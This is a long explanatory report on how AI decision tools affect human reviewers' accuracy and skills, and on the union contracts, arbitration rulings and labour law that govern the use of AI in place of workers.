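*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026, tested how estimates from a language model affected radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. In cancer cases, misleading estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage residents, while residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did about as well as before. Some of the gap reflected a lack of skill, since the early-stage residents chose the right category for only 44% of cancers even when the AI was right. Still, the result suggests that a period of relevant training can provide useful protection, and that decades of experience are not always necessary. This is encouraging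 for an employer that has lost its experienced staff, provided that someone is left to train the others.

Experience with AI tools may matter, as well as experience with the work. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that inaccurate AI predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, and by 9 points among those who had. When the AI withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong, clinicians who had used such tools recovered all 9 points, while the others recovered only 3 of their 12 and missed more diagnoses than they had without any AI. Some of them may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong with the patient.

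The wider evidence on experience is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, says earlier research is inconclusive about what makes people prone to automation bias. Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, while most of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were professionals doing familiar work, so this objection applies less to them, though no patient depended on their answers.

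Workload can matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. An employer that halves its review staff without reducing the caseload leaves less time for each correction, even if it keeps its best reviewers. Asking the AI to explain itself is not a dependable remedy, because explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

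### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using such a system for some of their patients. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that these doctors performed without AI. In these procedures, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced the system to 22.4% afterward, a drop of about a fifth.

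The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The patients who had unassisted procedures in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Comparing the results with those from clinics that did not introduce AI during the same months would have helped rule out some of these explanations.

A larger study in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

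| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The difference between the first and last phases was not statistically significant for either group. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which looks more like chance than deskilling.

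These results don't refute the Polish study. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it much.

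The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its system, but less so for an employer that uses one every day and expects its staff to step in whenever it fails, because those staff are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

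Other research suggests no loss, or even a gain. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady after a clinic introduced it, and the best doctors improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI got better results in their later work. But doctors also improve with time for many other reasons, and six people are too few to settle the matter.

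Some deskilling might be acceptable if results with AI are better. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, the detection rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. If AI raised the rate by 12.5 points in every assisted procedure and lowered it by 6 points in every unassisted one, patients would gain overall as long as doctors used it in more than about a third of procedures. But the size of the benefit is as uncertain as the size of the loss. The Danish gain was clear only among experts, while the Norwegian study, which used the same product, found a gain only among inexperienced doctors.

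In all these colonoscopy studies, doctors kept handling the instrument and looking at the screen themselves. People who supervise software that does the whole task get much less practice, so the studies may understate how much skill those people lose.

### When the system is better than its reviewers

A reviewer improves the result only if they are right often enough when they disagree with the AI system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while people and AI did better together at creating content.

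When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person usually lowered its accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. All of this research predates current systems. AI has improved since then, so a human reviewer probably now makes the result worse on more tasks.

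People can also make poor use of a system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomized trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial found a modest improvement, and other work suggests that physicians benefit more if they also get training in using AI.

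Teaching people to be suspicious of AI would not solve this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they were no more willing to accept correct advice.

Microsoft's diagnosis system shows how far AI can now outperform people. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their theories as results arrive. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system was right on 83% of the difficult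 cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. On the emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The system's lead was larger on the unusual cases. One would expect the opposite if machines handled the routine work and people were needed for the rest. A physician who was right in 36% of the difficult cases and always overruled the system when they disagreed would reduce accuracy on those cases from 83% to 36%.

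However, the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas in a hospital they could have called a specialist. The cases were also simulations, so the system never had to deal with a patient who left something out or a laboratory that mixed up two samples. The study also didn't test whether a physician could catch the system's mistakes in the remaining 17% of difficult cases. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

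Driverless cars have a much longer record outside the laboratory. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). These figures are evidence against the claim that replacing experienced people always makes an operation more dangerous.

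On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and made changes before resuming them. After the November ban, it stopped driverless freeway rides in every city and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

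A system can thus be much safer than people on average and still repeat a mistake that few human drivers would make. Construction closures account for a tiny share of the miles driven, so the average barely reflects how the cars behave there or how many people an accident there could hurt. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so results from older miles may not apply to the current cars.

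Waymo's record includes some human help, since remote staff can assist a car that has a problem. The record is good evidence that a company can remove the driver without making the roads more dangerous, but not that the company can do without people who know how to help a stuck car.

### A worked example

Whether a better system makes up for the loss of skilled reviewers depends on a few numbers. Suppose software makes decisions in 1,000 cases a day and reviewers can correct them. The number of errors that get through is:

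errors = N · e · (1 − d·s)

- N is the number of cases.
- e is the system's error rate.
- d is the share of errors that a reviewer corrects in the cases they check properly.
- s is the share of cases that reviewers have time to check properly. A reviewer who can check 100 cases a day but receives 200 has an s of 0.5.

The rough values for d, 0.455 for very experienced reviewers and 0.198 for inexperienced ones, come from the mammography experiment. The other numbers in the table are invented, and every reviewer is assumed to be able to check 100 cases a day.

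| System's error rate | Reviewers | Cases per reviewer | Errors made | Errors corrected | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 experienced | 100 | 50 | 23 | 27 |
| 5% | 10 inexperienced | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 5 inexperienced | 200 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 3% | 5 inexperienced | 200 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 1% | 5 inexperienced | 200 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1% | 10 experienced | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

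An employer that replaces ten experienced reviewers with five beginners lets through 45 errors a day instead of 27 if the system stays the same. If it also installs a system with a 3% error rate, the number returns to 27, and with a 1% error rate it falls much lower. Keeping the experienced reviewers and installing the 1% system would reduce it to 5, but the employer would have to pay for both.

In this example, the new system has to make about 40% fewer errors to offset the change in staff. That figure is low because even the experienced reviewers miss more than half of the errors. If they caught 90%, the new system would have to make almost 90% fewer. The case for keeping skilled reviewers therefore depends on how well they catch the system's errors, regardless of their skill at the original job or whether the law requires the review.

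The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they overrule a correct decision. Suppose the ten experienced reviewers wrongly change 1% of the system's correct decisions. With the 5% system, they add about 10 errors a day and correct 23, so they still reduce errors overall. With the 1% system, they again add about 10 but correct only 5, so the employer would have fewer errors without them. Reviewers can lower the accuracy of a good system in this way, as in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Reviewers who pass doubtful cases to a second person instead of changing them might avoid most of this harm.

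The formula also gives every error the same weight. Suppose two of the errors each day are of a rare, dangerous type, and the new system makes just as many of these as the old one. Experienced reviewers recognize 90% of them, so with the old system one gets through about every five days. The five beginners catch 10%, so nearly two get through every day. Total errors have fallen from 27 a day to 9, but nine times as many dangerous ones get through. A company could truthfully report the drop in total errors without knowing about the increase in dangerous ones.

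Bainbridge's argument implies that reviewers may also become less attentive as the system improves. If the system errs in 1% of cases, someone who checks 100 cases a day encounters about one error a day. At 0.01%, they encounter about one every 100 working days and have little reason to expect it. Errors were common in the mammography experiment, so reviewers of a more reliable system might catch a smaller share of them. However, radiologists may take more care with real patients, in which case the experiment's detection rates would be too low.

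An employer can test whether reviewers catch the system's errors by slipping cases with known errors into their normal work, provided that someone removes the errors before they can affect anyone. It would have to run the test both before and after dismissing the experienced reviewers. Counting corrections is a poor substitute, because the count falls both when the system makes fewer errors and when reviewers stop noticing them.

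## Union agreements and arbitration rulings: what workers have bargained for on AI

An employer with too few skilled reviewers may save money for years before anyone notices the errors that get through. A union can try to prevent this by negotiating a contract that requires the employer to warn staff before introducing AI, keep a certain number of people on each shift, or have a person check the software's output. Many of these requirements began as ways to protect jobs, and whether they also improve safety depends on the type of clause.

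| Clause | What the employer promises | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | To tell the union some time before introducing a system | Both jobs and safety, if staff use the time to examine the system |
| Duty to negotiate | To bargain over the system's effects, or over whether to use it | Both |
| Ban on replacement | Not to use certain machines, or not to use them in place of people | Jobs |
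| Job guarantee | Not to lay off current staff because of technology | Jobs, though it also keeps experienced people for a while |
| Retraining or severance | To teach staff new work, or to pay those who leave | Jobs and income |
| Staffing minimum | To employ at least a set number of people | Both |
| Human review | To have a person check the system's output | Safety |
| Protection for overriding or reporting | Not to punish staff who reject the system's output or report a fault | Safety |

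Contract clauses that cost an employer the same amount can have opposite effects on safety. If a company spends $100,000 on severance for its technicians, it loses their knowledge, but it can keep them by spending that money on training them to supervise the new system. US law requires employers to bargain over some changes in technology even without such clauses, but a contract can settle in advance what the employer owes.

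### Ports and hotels

The best-known union bargain over machines dates from October 1960, decades before workers were bargaining over AI, when the union of West Coast dockworkers and the shipping employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. The union gave up work rules that required more men than a job needed and let the employers bring in new equipment. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers.

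As the worker-voice theory predicts, the employers secured the workers' cooperation with a guarantee that the union could enforce. But the guarantee did not cover less senior dockworkers without full registration. The number of protected workers could also shrink as they retired, so the guarantee slowed the loss of experience but did not prevent it.

Guarantees can also expire. Rotterdam's dockworkers struck for 24 hours in January 2016 over automated container terminals, and later that year their unions won a promise of no compulsory layoffs until July 2020. A terminal planning to automate in 2021 could have agreed to this without changing its plans.

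After a three-day strike in October 2024, the union representing dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts negotiated a six-year contract that runs until September 2030. The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment and lets ports add partly automated equipment on terms that protect jobs. Such a ban improves safety only if workers do the job more safely than the machines would, and the clause doesn't require anyone to check whether they do.

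In Las Vegas, the Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with the largest casino companies require six months' notice of new technology. Workers who lose their jobs to it receive $2,000 for each year of service. This severance clause might also protect experienced workers, although nobody designed it to. Suppose a machine saves a hotel $5,000 a year for each job it replaces. The hotel recovers the severance for a worker with one year of service in about five months, but needs eight years to recover it for a worker with 20 years. This gives the hotel a reason to keep its longest-serving staff, though a larger saving would outweigh it.

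### Writers and actors

Hollywood's writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and both have since negotiated a second contract. According to Rutgers, the writers' strike ended after 148 days with limits on AI and minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms, the teams that plan a television series. The studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them came from AI, and could not force them to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*.

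The 2026 contract, which the writers approved with 90% in favor, runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030. It preserves the earlier AI protections, according to a summary by the writers' union (WGA, 2026). Studios must now notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, but the studios did not agree to pay. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) describes payment as a key demand that the union failed to win.

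The same article reports that the studios wanted looser staffing minimums for writers' rooms and that the union kept the existing ones. The union also extended a separate rule, which requires studios to employ two writers during filming besides the head writer, to more pay-television and expensive streaming shows from 2027. Unlike a job guarantee, a rule like this applies to the position rather than the person, so when a writer leaves, the studio has to hire another, who can then learn how a show is made.

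The actors' contract distinguishes between digital replicas and "synthetics." A digital replica imitates a particular actor, who has the right to consent and to be paid. A synthetic looks like a human performer but isn't recognizable as anyone. The 2023 contract already required producers to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic in a human role. Before the 2026 talks, people expected the union to demand that producers also pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reported that studio sources considered this a nonstarter because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

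The two sides settled on a weaker ban on synthetic performers, with a stronger penalty for breaking it. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers state that they don't intend to cast a synthetic performer in a part that a person would otherwise play, unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this value compared with both a digital replica and a live actor. If they break the agreement, the union can seek damages greater than the wages a human would have earned. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the first arbitrator to hear a case will have a lot of influence over its meaning. Actors approved the agreement on June 4, 2026, and it lasts until June 30, 2030.

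The actors also won a clause that bars producers from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. This limits an employer's ability to keep operating without the strikers, which earlier sections described at Amazon and Boston University. But producers don't need new consent for digital changes that stay within an actor's script, performance or recording, so they could probably keep altering existing footage during a strike.

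### Nurses

Nurses' contracts come closest to protecting safety directly, because a nurse who rejects a wrong AI recommendation may prevent an injury. About 15,000 nurses at three New York hospital systems went on strike on January 12, 2026. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai approved new contracts a month later. According to Fortune (2026), nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal and stayed out for 41 days before 93% voted for a revised deal.

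The contracts at Montefiore and Mount Sinai raised pay by more than 12% over three years. They also kept enforceable staffing standards and, for the first time at those hospitals, limited the use of AI, according to the union's account in Fierce Healthcare's *NYC's largest nurse strike ends after 41 days with NewYork-Presbyterian deal*. "Curbs" and "protections" in the announcements could mean anything from a committee that meets twice a year to a right to block an AI system, and these would affect patients very differently.

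Other contracts give nurses varying degrees of control over AI. Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital, also in New York State, won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it, according to their union's executive director, Pat Kane. In October 2024, nurses at 17 hospitals belonging to HCA, one of the largest US hospital companies, approved contracts that gave them "a say" in new technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. One HCA hospital, Mission in North Carolina, may not use AI without the union's approval, according to the union's description in Healthcare Brew. Requiring approval is much stronger than giving nurses a say, because it lets the union block a system that the hospital could otherwise install over nurses' objections.

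Some contracts also cover nurses who disagree with a system after it is installed, when a review before installation would not help them. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, offers sample wording that bars technology from limiting a nurse's "full exercise of clinical judgment". The union also tells members to fill in a standard objection form if they haven't had proper training on a system or if it threatens a patient's safety. The form helps staff escalate concerns because it creates a dated record that a manager can't easily deny having received.

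There is some evidence that nurses need this protection. In a survey of nurses that Healthcare Brew describes, 48% said automated reports often didn't match their own assessments, and 29% said they could not override the AI. These figures are self-reported, and a nurse who disagrees with a system isn't always right.

Explicit protection from punishment seems to be rarer in contracts than in unions' demands. National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients’ Bill of Rights* (2024) calls for a right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge", and AFT, a teachers' union that also represents nurses, lists protection from retaliation among its proposed topics for AI clauses. Most US union contracts let an employer discipline staff only for just cause, which may already give some protection, but a nurse would still have to argue afterwards that overriding the system was reasonable.

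The health care provider Kaiser Permanente and a group of its unions, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, tried to involve workers earlier. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls their 2025 agreement the first comprehensive effort by a major health care employer to give workers a voice in all phases of AI. The negotiators didn't all understand "inception", the point at which a project begins, the same way. The difference matters because a committee that first sees a system after the hospital has bought it can only advise on how to install it.

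### The Politico arbitration

An AI clause does little for workers if their employer can ignore it. One of the first tests of such a clause in the United States came at Politico, a political news organization. Its journalists and those at its sister publication, E&E News, formed a union, the PEN Guild, in 2021 and approved their first contract in 2024.

The contract requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must also meet its ethical standards and have human oversight. The first requirement can protect both jobs and quality, while the second mainly protects quality.

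The dispute concerned two products. The first, Live Summaries, produced running coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and of the vice-presidential debate that autumn. Politico published the summaries near the top of its home page without human editing. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars, and misattributed political actions. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), Politico removed these errors without publishing corrections.

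The second product, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with Capitol AI for subscribers to its expensive professional service. Subscribers could request a report of about 500 words on a topic, with headlines and citations to articles by Politico's journalists. Nobody on the editorial staff checked the reports. Some incorrectly described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law, and others contained made-up lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist.

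The union filed grievances, formal complaints that an employer has broken the contract. When these failed, the case went to arbitration, in which a private judge hears both sides and issues a binding decision. The union dates its grievances over both products to August 2024, but that date can only be right for the convention summaries, since Report-Builder did not exist for another seven months.

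At the hearing in July 2025, Politico argued that its editorial standards didn't apply to experimental AI tools. Its deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, conceded that he would not publish some of Report-Builder's output as articles because it did "not reflect reality". But he said the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*).

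If this defense had succeeded, employers outside journalism could also have avoided a human-review clause by giving the system to a department where nobody does reviews. The argument about experiments is more reasonable, because a company has to be able to try things out. But Politico tried these tools on its home page and on paying customers, when it could have tested them privately first.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had introduced two AI products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. He wrote that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI "as used in these instances" could not yet rival human work. He was comparing unedited AI output from 2024 and 2025 with articles that human editors had checked, so his remark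 is weak evidence of how newer systems, or the same systems with an editor, would perform.

Politico's chief executive and its top editor told staff they respected the decision but said the company had to "adapt quickly" to competition from new AI products. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) gives their full statement, in which they do not dispute the errors.

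The arbitrator ruled in the union's favor but did not decide what should happen to the products. After months of negotiation, Politico reached a settlement with the union in May 2026, agreeing to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The case shows that workers can enforce notice and human-review clauses, but slowly. The contract required 60 days' notice before launch. The remedy came 21 months after the convention and about 14 months after Report-Builder went live. In medicine or aviation, a faulty system could do a lot of harm in that time.

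The penalty may also have been too weak to deter other employers. The union's announcement of the settlement mentions no payment. Suppose a tool brings in $20,000 a month, and a company expects the union to block it in bargaining. If the company breaks the contract by launching the tool anyway, and only has to switch it off after 14 months, it gains $280,000 in revenue and comes out ahead unless legal fees and embarrassment outweigh that. The damages in the actors' new contract address this problem better, although no one yet knows how large an award would be.

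Politico's contract also doesn't give the union a veto. The company can introduce another AI tool if it gives notice, bargains honestly and provides human oversight. Human oversight is the condition that protects readers, and its value depends on how much time and skill the editor has. A 2024 contract at another publisher, Ziff Davis, requires "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities", according to Nieman Lab. That clause specifies who must do the reviewing but doesn't limit how many AI articles one editor may have to review in a day.

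### How common AI clauses are

The most frequently cited figures are that 20% of European service-sector unions have an agreement on AI and 42% are in talks. They appear in *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), published by the EU agency Eurofound, but they come from a survey done for UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation. The survey report, *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services sectors* by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, shows that both figures are less reliable than they appear.

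The survey ran from May to September 2023 and drew 148 union representatives from 32 countries. The 20% figure is based on only 90 responses, so about 18 people said they had an agreement. Another 69% said they had none, and 11% didn't know of any. Several respondents could have come from the same union, and representatives interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The 42% includes discussions that were not strictly collective bargaining.

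The survey also defined AI mainly as technology for managing workers remotely, such as software that monitors them or schedules their shifts. Data protection and privacy were among the unions' priorities. An agreement could count toward the 20% without mentioning replacing staff or checking the output of AI.

National counts give a rough comparison:

- In Spain, 110 of 1,773 collective agreements in 2023, or about 6%, regulated the introduction of new technology of any kind. Some experts think that fewer dealt with AI specifically.
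- In France, researchers found 242 company agreements that mentioned AI, signed by 160 organizations. The proportion of agreements mentioning it doubled between 2018 and 2023. About 35% of the agreements that mentioned AI also discussed employment, compared with 4% of all company agreements.
- In Germany, a 2024 study identified eight examples of agreements with AI clauses.

These figures are already old by the standards of AI. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) reports that a second round of research in 2025 found many more clauses, especially in Spain and Italy. The Italian agreements often name a particular technology, such as AI agents in call centers, which makes it easier to tell whether an employer has complied. One of the project's partners warned that even the best agreement is worthless if management ignores it.

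Some older agreements cover AI without mentioning it, so a count of clauses containing "AI" would miss them. A Belgian national agreement from 1983 requires employers to provide written information and consult workers' representatives, including on health and safety, before introducing technology with major effects on staff. In Britain, a 2019 agreement between the GMB union and the delivery company Hermes lets the union carry out safety assessments after incidents and lets workers contest decisions made by software.

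About eight in nine US workers have no union representation, so they would have no AI clause even if every union contract included one. Unionized workers may not have one either. In Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university rejects a union's proposed AI language and asserts a right to use AI "in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns at a joint committee, which can discuss them but cannot stop anything.

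### The employers' case and the unions' reply

Employers have long complained that unions use safety to defend unnecessary jobs. American railroads fought for years to remove firemen from diesel locomotives, which lacked the steam boilers that firemen were originally hired to tend. The union argued that a second person keeping lookout made trains safer. Even if that is true, it is a poor reason to employ thousands of people if a cheaper device would prevent the same accidents.

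A more serious objection is that these clauses can delay technology that would save lives. Operating a port crane from an office keeps a worker away from moving containers, and driverless taxis have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The harm from delay depends heavily on the type of clause. Suppose a new system would prevent 12 injuries a year. A 60-day notice period would allow about 2 injuries that the system would have prevented. Suppose some systems also have a hidden fault that would cause 20 injuries before anyone fixed it, and that workers would find it during those 60 days. The delay is then worthwhile if more than one system in ten has such a fault. A ban lasting a six-year contract would allow 72 injuries, which is much harder to justify.

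The notice period need not cost the employer anything if it gives notice while still testing the system. This is a good argument for early consultation and against clauses that prohibit a machine outright.

Employers also object to writing rules for uses of AI that don't exist yet. The Hollywood studios have generally resisted doing so, and they have a point, because a rule based on the AI of 2023 could be useless or harmful by 2030. The actors' contract deals with this by leaving the details to negotiation over each production. The union expects each negotiation to take about a month, which producers would have to build into their schedules. The approach is flexible, but employers dislike the delay and uncertainty it creates. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, describes the uncertainty as a deterrent.

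Unions reply that workers often know best how a system will affect their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 with a research arm of the main US union federation, makes the same argument and adds that workers need a union to turn this knowledge into protection. The Politico journalists recognized errors that the tools' builders had let through. The research on European workplaces in an earlier section is also evidence against the idea that worker representation generally blocks technology.

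Unions can sometimes accept a safer machine and bargain over who benefits from it. Crabtree-Ireland said that if a producer wanted a synthetic performer because a scene was too dangerous for a human, the union would ask why it couldn't use a digital replica of an actor instead. Neither option would put anyone at risk of injury, but the actor would be paid for the replica. The West Coast dockworkers made a similar choice in 1960. This approach answers the safety objection better than the cost objection, because the employer still has to share its savings.

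### Unions disagree with each other

Unions have no single position on AI, because some of their members gain from it. Electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers build AI data centers, and the federation of building trades unions has supported the construction boom. A call-center worker replaced by AI may belong to the same national labor federation as the electrician who wired the data center it runs in. Construction jobs end when the building is finished, but the next project may already be under way.

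*The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes National Nurses United as one of the earliest and most forceful union opponents of AI in its members' workplaces. Unions can take different approaches even within one company. At Kaiser Permanente, the Alliance unions negotiated a partnership, while the California Nurses Association, which is outside the Alliance, had protested against AI in 2024.

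These differences partly reflect what each union's members stand to lose, and partly a disagreement over whether workers can influence a system more by helping to introduce it or by threatening to block it. The two approaches can work together, because an employer has more reason to listen to a committee if the union could otherwise stop the project. But a union that helps choose a system may find it awkward to criticize it later, which could make the union a weaker channel for reporting faults.

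A conflict between current and future workers gets less attention. Because current members vote on contracts and people the employer will never hire do not, severance and job guarantees win support more easily than a promise to keep training beginners.

### Has any clause made an operation safer?

There is very little direct evidence that union AI clauses prevent harm. The clearest case is Politico, where a clause led to the removal of a faulty AI system, Report-Builder, and the harm prevented was misinformation, not injury. Nobody measured how many false statements readers saw before and after the removal, or whether subscribers then turned to a less accurate source.

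Staffing minimums have indirect support. Research on hospitals generally associates more nurses per patient with fewer deaths, and the New York strike study found the clearest rise in deaths among patients who needed the most nursing. But that evidence is about the number and quality of nurses, not AI, and a hospital could meet its staffing minimum while still giving every nurse an AI system they can't override.

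The evidence on human review is the most discouraging. In the previous section's experiments, even very experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions, and adding a person sometimes made a good system worse. A clause that requires review without specifying the reviewer's expertise, workload or power to stop the system may protect a job without catching many errors.

HCA's hospitals could provide a better test. The company runs well over a hundred hospitals, and only 17 of them gained the new contract language in 2024. If HCA introduced the same AI system at all its hospitals, researchers could compare the change in patient injuries at those 17 with the change at similar hospitals without the clause. They would need to count injuries from patients' records as well as staff reports, because a clause that protects people who speak up should increase reporting even if the hospital is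 becoming safer.

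## Labor law: when replacing organized workers with machines is unlawful

Workers whose contract does not cover AI have to rely on general labor law. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who organize, bargain or strike. But no court has directly decided whether an employer may permanently automate the jobs of striking workers.

### Strikers and their jobs

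Under US law, workers who strike against an employer's unlawful conduct can ordinarily get their jobs back, even if the employer has promised those jobs to someone else. Workers who strike over pay or working conditions, known as an economic strike, have weaker protection.

The rule on replacing economic strikers comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Labor Board v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.* (1938). A telegraph company brought in staff from other cities to cover for its strikers and later took back all but five of the strikers. The company lost the case because it had excluded those five for being active in the union. But the Court also said that an employer may replace strikers to keep its business running and need not dismiss the replacements when the strike ends.

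The U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Fleetwood Trailer Co.* (1967) dealt with strikers' jobs that no replacement had filled. About half of the 110 workers at a maker of mobile homes went on strike in August 1964, and the company cut production from 20 homes a week to 10. When the strike ended, six strikers asked for their jobs and the company had none to offer. Two months later, as production recovered, it hired six new people instead of the strikers. The Court held this unlawful. An employer that refuses to take strikers back must prove it had "legitimate and substantial business justifications". If it can't, the strikers win without proving that the employer was hostile to the union.

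The NLRB had suggested that eliminating the job for genuine reasons unrelated to labor relations, such as efficiency, could be one such justification. This would cover some automation, but the Court declined to rule on that question because Fleetwood had not changed its production methods.

Automation can leave strikers worse off than human replacements do. Under *Fleetwood*, strikers keep a claim to their jobs until they find equivalent work elsewhere. In *Laidlaw Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board*, a U.S. Court of Appeals held that this also applies to strikers whose jobs have gone to permanent replacements. If a fifth of the replacements quit each year, nearly half of their jobs will reopen within three years. Jobs taken over by software don't reopen through turnover, so the strikers who held them may wait forever for an opening.

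### A presumption of retaliation

Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, proposes that the NLRB presume retaliation whenever an employer starts automating strikers' jobs after an economic strike begins. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that it had already automated much of the work before the strike, or that the technology had improved enough during the strike to change whether automating was worthwhile.

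Lower courts have sometimes allowed employers to eliminate strikers' jobs. Gantt cites a ruling that an employer need not rehire a striker if it had good business reasons for deciding that the job was no longer economical. He also cites a case in which an employer's secrecy about hiring permanent replacements counted as evidence that it wanted to break the union.

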